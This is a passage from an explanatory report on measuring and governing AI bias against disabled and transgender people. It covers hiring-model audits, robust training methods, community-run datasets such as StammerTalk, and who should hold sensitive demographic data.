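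The models had to choose one of three equally qualified candidates, so even a slight preference could have decided most of the choices. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) give a better idea of the size of the effect in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. They tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations and varied the candidates' qualifications as well as their stated sex, race and disability, which let them compare the effect of a stated disability with that of a qualification.

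On average, models trained to follow instructions and human preferences chose disabled candidates 6% less often than equally qualified candidates without a disability, though some models favoured disabled candidates. In past experiments, human employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses. The comparison is rough because the human experiments used different applications and counted employers' replies. Even a small bias can do a lot of harm if many employers use the same model.

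The researchers compared ten of these models with versions from before this training. The training made the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large, but it increased the advantage the models gave women and Black candidates. One reason may be that the training data cover disability less. The researchers could examine these data for only one family of models, Olmo-3. In its safety examples, disability came up less often than race or gender, and the difference was greatest in examples containing arguments for equal treatment.

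A model can also choose a disabled candidate but describe that person in a demeaning way. In *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025), six models wrote 2,820 conversations between two imaginary hiring managers. The researchers looked for eight kinds of harmful language, such as doubting a candidate's competence because of a disability or valuing the candidate only as a symbol of diversity. They found at least one kind in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates and in 43.3% of those about a candidate with no stated identity.

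The second figure comes from only 60 conversations, but it is high enough to suggest that the definitions are broad. They cover, for instance, a remark that people with the right tools "can be just as productive as anyone else". The two figures still differ greatly. All the transgender candidates also had a disability, so the test can't show how the models treat a transgender candidate without one.

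The way researchers ask the question can even reverse the result. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests of gender bias on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight tests detected bias. Most of those that forced the model to make a decision showed models favouring women, while those that let it write freely tended to show traditional stereotypes. The eight tests agreed no better than chance on which models were more biased, scoring 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

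Guey and colleagues did not test for disability bias, but the warning applies there too. Employers can't pick the fairest model from a single published score. They need to test the model with their own instructions and job descriptions, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

### Why a fair response to a word is not enough

A paired-input test measures how a system responds to a sign of identity, but many failures that harm disabled people involve no such sign. The applicants in Trewin's example lost their chance of an interview because an inaccessible test slowed them down. Adding the word "blind" to an invented CV would not have revealed that.

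Suppose that hiring software has two faults. Naming an organisation for deaf people on a CV raises the chance of rejection by 10 percentage points, but only one deaf applicant in ten names one. The software also transcribes deaf applicants' speech badly in video interviews, which raises their chance of rejection by 15 points. If the two effects simply add up, the real gap is

$$0.1 \times 10 + 15 = 16 \text{ points}$$

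The paired-input test finds a gap of 10 points. If the company fully corrects that fault, the real gap falls only from 16 points to 15.

The method is more useful when an auditor suspects that a particular clue affects a model's decisions. Britain's benefits department, for example, could copy past requests for advances, add a former name to each copy, and count how often its fraud model flags the copies but not the originals. No claimant would have to disclose anything. The department would learn whether a name change makes the model more likely to flag a request, but not how many transgender claimants have records that show one.

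### Training for the worst-off group without knowing who is in it

Engineers usually train a model to make its average error as small as possible, which lets it neglect small groups. Distributionally robust optimisation instead reduces the error of whichever group is doing worst. If the groups are known, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\; L_g(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable settings and $L_g$ for its average error on group *g*. Training gives more weight to the group with the highest error, so the model improves most for that group.

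Even with labels, this kind of training doesn't always work. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, tested software that classifies faces by gender. They grouped the pictures by people's race and age and by conditions such as lighting and blur. Accuracy for the worst combination was up to 26 percentage points below overall accuracy. They tried several remedies, including this kind of training, but none consistently removed the gaps.

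Another version needs no labels. The engineer chooses only the size of the smallest group to protect, as a share α of all *N* people in the training data. In its simplest form, the aim becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{|S|\,\ge\,\alpha N}\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\ell_i(\theta)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's error on person *i* and *S* can be any set of at least αN people. The worst such set consists of the people with the highest errors. In each round of training, the engineer's software finds those people, adjusts the model to serve them better, and looks again.

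This guarantees a limit on the average error of any group above a given size. If the worst-served 0.5% of people in the data have an average error of 12%, no group at least that large in the same data can have a higher average. Tomasev and colleagues see this as an advantage because the protection extends to any marginalised group. But it also covers every other set of people, and the worst-served set may have nothing to do with discrimination.

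Suppose a speech recogniser has 100,000 users. It gets 15% of words wrong for the 500 who are transgender, 60% for another 500 who dictate beside busy roads, and 5% for everyone else. With α at 0.5%, training concentrates on the people beside the roads. It could reduce their error rate to 40% and leave the rate for transgender users at 15%, still three times the rate for most users. Some of the highest errors may also come from mistakes in the reference transcripts, so the model would be learning from wrong answers in those cases.

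The guarantee is even less useful for yes-or-no decisions. If a system wrongly rejects 10% of applicants, the worst-served 0.5% are all people it wrongly rejected, so the guaranteed upper limit on any group's failure rate is 100%.

A related method, adversarially reweighted learning, considers only groups that can be identified from other data, such as people with the same postcode. This makes it less likely to give extra weight to unrelated individuals. But it can protect transgender users only if something in the data distinguishes them, and someone could use the same information to out them. Neither method lets an auditor measure the gap before or after training.

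### Asking the people affected

Some harms don't appear as a difference in error rates. A free chatbot might answer everyone equally well and still use what people tell it about their gender or mental health to choose advertisements. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where the organisation Queer in AI presented this case and three others: a therapy chatbot for queer young people, software that removes sexually explicit pictures, and the work of labelling hateful posts to train moderation systems.

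Sixteen queer people attending an AI conference worked in four groups. Each group spent 30 minutes on one case, listing possible harms and the stage of development where each began. All four traced harms to early decisions about what the system was for and which data to collect. The group discussing picture removal, for instance, asked who had defined "sexually explicit" and whose norms the definition reflected, whereas an auditor who compares removal rates takes that definition as given.

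The participants also thought a chatbot might do more good than harm for a young person with no safe access to a therapist.

Pranav and colleagues admit that they did not compare the workshop with a technical audit of the same systems, so they can't show that it finds harms an audit would miss. The groups also used the same worksheet, which may have led them to similar conclusions. Participants discussed types of system instead of real products, and most had technical knowledge that other users lack. The workshop produced a good list of possible harms to investigate, but no evidence of how often any of them happens.

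A community can also collect its own measurements. Parsons (2026), in *Revealed*, reports an investigation by the news outlet QueerAF, which surveyed its readers and turned their concerns into 168 questions about transgender people. It asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question. Of the 504 answers, 94% contained at least one legal or medical term, sometimes even when the question was about something else.

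The readers raised a concern that a standard test might have missed. But many of the questions were about health care or policy, where such terms are hard to avoid. Asking the same questions about another group would show how much of the 94% is specific to transgender people.

### A complaint about a hiring test

On October 6, 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its Northern California affiliate asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring tests. Their complaint focuses on Emotify, a test of "emotional intelligence" in which candidates match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. According to the ACLU (2026), the test closely resembles tests clinicians use to diagnose autism, so it may screen out autistic people who could do the job well.

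The announcement gives no pass rates for autistic candidates, and the claim remains an allegation. But part of the legal argument does not depend on a gap in pass rates. US law bans both disability questions and medical examinations before a conditional job offer, and the ACLU argues that a hiring test likely to reveal autism probably counts as one or the other. On this view, a low score acts as an identity label assigned without the candidate's consent.

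Someone making this kind of complaint can challenge a test's content without knowing which applicants were autistic. The complaint can also give officials a reason to demand records that outside auditors can't see. This approach works best when the suspicious feature is visible. In Trewin's example, nobody could have found the fault by reading the questions, because it lay in how the test worked with a screen reader.

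### Volunteers who describe themselves

An investigator could estimate the missing pass rates by testing volunteers. If 70% of non-autistic people and 50% of autistic people pass a test like Emotify, a study with about 90 volunteers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Criteria's customers would not have to ask any applicant about autism. The result would not show whether the test measures something the job requires, and volunteers may be calmer during the test than people who need the work.

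Researchers can also collect volunteers' data once and use them to test many systems, as the speech projects do with recordings. Sony AI did this for pictures with its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, released in 2025. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries, who agreed to take part and gave details about themselves, including their pronouns, age and ancestry. Unlike a paired-input test, such a collection can show how well software works on real faces. The labels come from the people in the pictures, so the test doesn't depend on an observer's guess about their gender.

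Pronouns don't reveal who is transgender, however, since most trans women use "she", as other women do. Even if the benchmark recorded transgender identity, a random group of 1,981 people would include only about ten transgender people. A useful test would have to deliberately recruit many more, which would create the kind of collection that Francis and her colleagues warned about for voices. Developers can also train their software on a public test set, and a good score is then weak evidence of how the software treats people outside the set.

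## Who should hold the data and decide how it is used?

Someone has to store the recordings or photographs that volunteers contribute to a test set, decide which researchers may use them, and respond if a court demands them. That could be the company whose system is being tested, a public statistics body such as the US Census Bureau, an independent intermediary such as a university, or an organisation run by disabled or transgender people themselves.

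### Four possible holders

| | Company | Public statistics body | Independent intermediary | Community organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the categories? | Its product and legal teams | Officials, often after public consultation | The intermediary, with its clients or funders | Organisers who belong to the group |
| Who may refuse a use? | Managers, who may want the use themselves | Officials, within limits set by law | The intermediary, if its agreements allow | The organisers |
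| Who can be compelled to hand data over? | The company | The body, unless a confidentiality law protects individual answers | The intermediary, or each organisation that holds a part | The organisation, or volunteers who are legally responsible |
| Who pays? | The company | Taxpayers | Companies, foundations or governments | Volunteers, donors and grants |

The company that runs a system can match labels to its results more easily than any outsider, and it can fix the problems it finds. It also has the most to gain from using the labels for other purposes.

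A statistics agency has stricter rules than a company and no product to sell. Public pressure can influence its categories, as the 12,000 comments on the American disability questions showed. However, it rarely has a company's error rates, so it can supply population figures for an audit but usually can't carry one out. It also depends on a government that may not want a group counted. American agencies removed gender identity questions from 338 data collections in about a year, mostly without formal public comment.

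An intermediary can refuse requests that a company might accept. For *Govern With, Not For*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight advocates for people who stutter, including one who helps run a widely used database of disfluent speech. She had turned down a request to use the recordings in an art installation because the speakers had not given them for that purpose. She had also removed a contributor's data years after the person had agreed to share it.

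Funding from technology companies can weaken that independence. Ashwin and colleagues warn that these companies often fund the organisations that are supposed to monitor them, and call for independent funding. An intermediary that depends on a company's fees may hesitate to publish a bad result about that company's product.

None of the four can promise to resist a court order, not even an intermediary that splits the labels between several organisations.

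Li and colleagues also surveyed 149 people who stutter, 83 in China and 66 in the United States. In both countries, respondents were most willing to share their speech with universities and stuttering non-profits, less willing to share it with government agencies, and least willing to share it with companies and the media. Because the researchers recruited through stuttering organisations, the respondents may trust such organisations more than other people who stutter do.

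Respondents' distrust of companies as data holders did not always mean they opposed commercial uses of their data. Chinese respondents rated the use of their data for commercial products at 4.31 out of 5, compared with 3.20 among Americans. Both groups wanted someone to check data users' qualifications and motives first, rating this at 4.36 and 4.15 respectively. An intermediary that decides which companies get access would fit these answers better than a company's private collection or an unrestricted public one.

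### Collections run by companies and universities

Experts have led most efforts to collect AI data from disabled people. *Designing an Online Infrastructure for Collecting AI Data from People with Disabilities* (Park, Bragg and colleagues, 2021) tested a website where disabled people could upload photographs, speech and videos. Li and Wu (2024), in *I Want to Publicize My Stutter*, cite that study as evidence that inaccessible tasks can cause contributors stress and that people worry about privacy. Li and Wu are less clear about why people took part, describing money as a common motive in one passage but citing the same study in another as evidence that contributors ranked money low.

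Companies and universities have also built large speech collections. *Learnings from curating a trustworthy, well-annotated, and useful dataset* (Jiang, Tobin and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's Project Euphonia as an effort to improve recognition of disordered speech. Li and Wu give its size as more than 1,400 hours of recordings. The training data in the second release of the Speech Accessibility Project's corpus come from 1,157 people, according to *SAPC2*, a repackaged copy on a dataset-sharing site.

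The project's data use agreement restricts access, and the copy carries a warning not to redistribute it. One user copied an earlier release, *SAPC1*, from another user's copy. The copies of both releases keep each contributor's recordings in a separate file, so one person's speech is easy to delete. But if a contributor withdraws, someone still has to find every copy and persuade its holder to delete the file.

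Disabled people supply the data for such collections but seldom decide what the labels mean. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (Tang, Li and Wu, 2026) examined the consequences for Sep-28k, a set of 28,000 three-second podcast clips of people who stutter. Trained annotators who were not clinicians had marked the types of stuttering in each clip. Their agreement with each other, on a scale where 1 is full agreement, was 0.25 for blocks, in which speech stops, and 0.11 for prolonged sounds. When researchers who stutter reviewed 2,621 of the clips, they changed the labels on more than a quarter.

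Tang and colleagues wrote new rules for annotating their existing recordings of 51 English speakers who stutter. They worked with people who stutter and speech therapists, who drew attention to changes in breathing and to silences that developers often cut from training data. Yet even people with long experience of stuttering often heard the same speech differently. Putting the people being labelled in charge of the categories can correct outsiders' mistakes, but it won't produce labels that everyone accepts.

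### A dataset made by people who stutter

StammerTalk, an online community for Chinese-speaking people who stutter, put its own members in charge of collecting all the speech recordings. Li and Wu followed the project from the start. Two volunteers who stutter, Rong in Austria and Lezhi in the United States, ran the recording sessions on evenings and weekends. By December 2023 they had recorded 70 people for about an hour each, split evenly between conversation and voice commands.

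The volunteers accepted anyone who identified as a person who stutters, without the screening common in expert-led projects. They also had annotators write down every repeated word and sound, so that software would not learn to leave them out. The annotators did not stutter, and Rong considered their work good enough only after three rounds of training and correction.

A Chinese data company provided the annotation for free. Contributors received about $14 each, partly from Rong's own money. *Our Collective Voices* (2025), a later study that used the recordings to test and retrain speech recognisers, acknowledges support from a US public grant.

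StammerTalk had no legal status in any country, so a few volunteers became its data controllers, the people legally responsible for personal data. They took on liability that a company would normally bear, and a court that wanted the recordings could pursue them personally. They also had to comply with Chinese, European and American privacy law. Members of an online community come and go, and if a controller leaves, there may be nobody to answer deletion requests.

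Of the 55 contributors who answered a survey, 52 were satisfied with their session, and 29 put payment among their least important reasons for taking part. These answers may be biased, because Rong had interviewed many of the contributors and personally invited them all to the survey. Li and Wu also work for AImpower.org, StammerTalk's partner in the project. Still, more than 40 people had volunteered within days of the first announcement, for a small payment.

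Many people stuttered less than usual in the friendly setting of a conversation with someone else who stutters, which was a problem for the data. The interviewers therefore asked some harder questions, like those in a job interview, and encouraged contributors to stutter on purpose. Of 49 contributors who described their difficulties, 17 found deliberate stuttering hard. Deliberate stutters may also differ from real ones, so a speech recogniser that handles the deliberate ones well could still fail on real ones in an ordinary phone call.

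### Should the recordings be public?

Sheppard and colleagues present StammerTalk as a contrast to the usual advice to keep sensitive speech data under tight security, because community members pressed for public release. Li and Wu, however, report that the two organisers disagreed, even though contributors had agreed to non-commercial sharing. Rong wanted to release the recordings under a non-commercial licence, while Lezhi had legal and privacy concerns and wanted to publish only analyses and trained models.

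Lezhi said, "I want to publicize my stutter," but someone can be open about their own stutter and still hesitate to publish conversations with 70 other people.

Those conversations often covered intimate parts of contributors' lives. The volunteers cut personal details and encouraged people to use false names, but a voice is hard to anonymise because the patterns that make it useful for research can also identify the speaker. Lezhi's alternative would reduce this risk but not remove it, because a model can reveal whose recordings it was trained on.

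The public release was a compromise. According to StammerTalk's dataset page, it contains 43 hours of speech by 66 people, made up of 64 of the 70 contributors and the two volunteers. It leaves out the other six contributors because not everyone had given the same consent. Users have to accept conditions and share their contact details. The dataset appears under AImpower.org's name, so a community-led project came to rely partly on an intermediary.

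The Library of Disfluent Voices, another collection by a stuttering organisation, goes further by making its recordings openly available online, and many contributors use their real names. Alex (a pseudonym), one of the organisers Li and colleagues interviewed, thinks the rewards probably outweigh the risks, because contributors knew that the project was public and that musicians would use their voices.

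But the organisers had little time or money for legal help, and they used ChatGPT to write most of their release form. The form allows a broad range of future uses. Alex realised only later that a technology company might want the recordings for a different project. Community control did not prevent function creep here, because the organisers had signed away much of their power to refuse new uses before they knew which ones they might object to.

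### Why the same choice could harm transgender speakers

Sheppard and colleagues ask what would change if queer people built a speech dataset. They offer a framework of questions but have not yet used it to create one. One question is whether the recordings should be public at all. Publication might help some speakers be openly proud of who they are, but it could also help others target them.

Many people who stutter reveal it whenever they speak, although some hide it by avoiding difficult words. A transgender woman's colleagues may not know that she is transgender, so publishing her voice in a collection of transgender speech could reveal it to them.

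A transgender speaker's voice may change through hormone therapy or training. If a public dataset contains recordings from before and after, anyone who can match them learns about the speaker's transition. Suppose a speaker was labelled a man when she was recorded at 20 and now lives as a woman. A researcher might want to keep both labels to test how software handles changing voices, but the speaker might want the old one removed because it is wrong about her and can out her. To let her change it, whoever holds the data must be able to find her entry, which means keeping some link between her recordings and her identity.

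Sheppard and colleagues also ask how people could revoke their data. A holder that restricts access could delete a speaker's data from the main copy and require approved users to do the same. After a public release, the holder can't know who has a copy. A hostile government also wouldn't need to demand the data from the holder, because officials could download it like anyone else.

Databrary, a library of research videos of children, has a stricter model that requires researchers to complete ethics training and belong to an institution with an ethics review board. These requirements keep out many people who might misuse the videos, but they would also exclude an unregistered group like StammerTalk. If a community adopted the same rule for its own recordings, it could deny access to the people in them while granting it to universities.

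The framework lets people choose how to take part, but some decisions have to be collective. Anyone who publishes queer speech makes it easier for others to build software that claims to detect queer voices. Sheppard and colleagues therefore ask which decisions need the group's agreement. They also criticise StammerTalk because its organisers designed the project before the other contributors had a say. A community organisation can represent its members badly, particularly when two people do most of the work.

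### What published guidance asks for

The fullest advice to companies and public bodies on these choices is *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines*, which McCullough and Villeneuve (2025) wrote for Partnership on AI. The guidelines cover the stages from planning and consent through analysis to removal of the data. Each stage has a list of risks, baseline requirements and recommended practices, according to *How to build data justice into AI systems*, a Data Values Digest article by one of the guidelines' developers. Under the guidelines, organisations should let people choose how to identify themselves, work out with them what "fair" means, renew consent over time, and focus on those most at risk.

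In *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights organisation, Bogen (2024) advises organisations to consider methods that avoid storing sensitive labels in a form that anyone could easily link to individuals. Where organisations do hold labels, she recommends combining controls such as encryption, limits on storage time and reviews of each proposed use. She also warns that too much deference to privacy can obstruct efforts to find discrimination. Organisations should still test when data is missing, but the gaps do not justify collecting everything.

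For gender identity, León-Giraldo and his co-authors set conditions in *Between Statistical Invisibility and Surveillance*, which they phrase as questions:

- Does a legitimate health or public purpose require the information?
- Are the categories accurate?
- Did the communities concerned help to design them?
- Will collection lead to resources or accountability?
- Is there protection against surveillance and other harmful uses?

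The question about resources or accountability is the hardest to satisfy because, although many companies could encrypt a label, few would promise in advance to fix whatever problems they find by using it. Britain's benefits department would have struggled to meet this condition, since it kept using its fraud model after finding large disparities by age and nationality.

All this guidance recommends involving the affected people early and limiting how organisations use their data, but the writers disagree about whether collection should be the default. Aboulafia and colleagues, writing for the same organisation as Bogen, want disability data collected wherever other demographic data are collected. León-Giraldo and his co-authors reject a general rule like this for gender identity, and Ashwin and colleagues would normally leave gender out.

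Part of this difference comes from the two labels. Organisations often forget disability or consider it too difficult to ask about, and a standing rule would correct that. For a transgender person, an unnecessary question may do more harm than an omission. But the rule can go wrong even for disability, because recording customers' race without good reason doesn't give an employer a good reason to record their disabilities.

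### Does anyone follow the guidance?

There is little evidence that organisations follow inclusive data guidelines. *Prioritizing Equity in Algorithmic Systems through Inclusive Data Guidelines* (2024), from the non-profit Partnership on AI, reports that companies often write their own rules for fairness testing because formal regulation is lacking, and that they rely mainly on statistical tests using demographic data. This describes practice before the final guidelines came out, so it can't show whether the guidelines changed anything.

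Some companies use the recommended controls. Apple limits how long it keeps its test data, and LinkedIn encrypts its calculations. But these measures mainly protect the data. They don't give users a say in how fairness is defined or the power to stop a test, either of which would transfer some of the company's authority to users.

Community organisations can lack expertise in data governance. Li and colleagues chose advocates with strong community ties and experience of stuttering data, but few had had the time or capacity to study governance. Alex's use of ChatGPT suggests that ready-made consent forms and free legal advice would help such groups more than additional principles.

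### The case for refusing to be counted

Researchers who improve consent forms and make storage safer still assume that the group should take part. Li and colleagues cite Tuck and Yang, who argue for a right to refuse research. On this view, people may withhold their data when a system does not offer them safety, accountability or a share in authorship.

The argument is strongest where a government is hostile. In Texas, officials have investigated the parents of transgender children and sought lists of people who changed the sex on their driving licences. Even a trustworthy university there could lose a court case over its data. The data would help transgender people only if someone acted on the findings, and a government that denies transgender people exist is unlikely to do so, though its officials could still use the names.

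Refusal also protects people better when others refuse too. In the earlier workplace example, a blank answer had a 20% chance of belonging to a transgender person when few colleagues left the question blank. If everyone left it blank, the chance would fall to 0.5%, the same as for any employee picked at random. A group can't get this protection by itself, because it depends on colleagues outside the group also refusing to answer.

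Refusal harms the people who are missing from the data. León-Giraldo and colleagues studied death certificates in Colombia, which have long omitted transgender identities. The omission makes it harder for officials to recognise deaths and violence among transgender people as a public problem, and anyone who wants to deny the problem can point to the lack of figures.

When only cautious people refuse to share their data, decisions rest on data from people who have less to fear. Among the StammerTalk contributors who answered the survey, 87% were under 35, and 84% had already had therapy, joined a support group or had other contact with stuttering support. In the later survey by Li and colleagues, 62% of the Chinese respondents said they often or always avoided speaking situations because of their stutter. People who do so seem unlikely to volunteer to record an hour of speech. A speech recogniser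 trained on confident volunteers may handle repeated sounds but not the odd word choices of someone trying to hide a stutter.

A queer collection could have the same weakness. Sheppard and colleagues note that Queer in AI's members mostly come from richer countries and speak English. If a company used their voices to show that its product worked for queer people, queer speakers elsewhere would have no data to contradict it. Sheppard and colleagues want such projects to state clearly whom they leave out. That would make the company's claim more honest, but it would not make the product work better for the people left out.

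Someone who refuses can answer this objection by saying that complete data would require those in most danger to take the greatest risk. A company can first look for other evidence, by testing its system on invented inputs or inviting volunteers in safer places, and it can limit its claims to the people it has tested. If a family in Texas keeps a transgender teenager's voice out of a dataset, speech software may recognize the teenager's speech less accurately than that of volunteers in California, but the family may reasonably accept this to avoid a visit from child protection officials.
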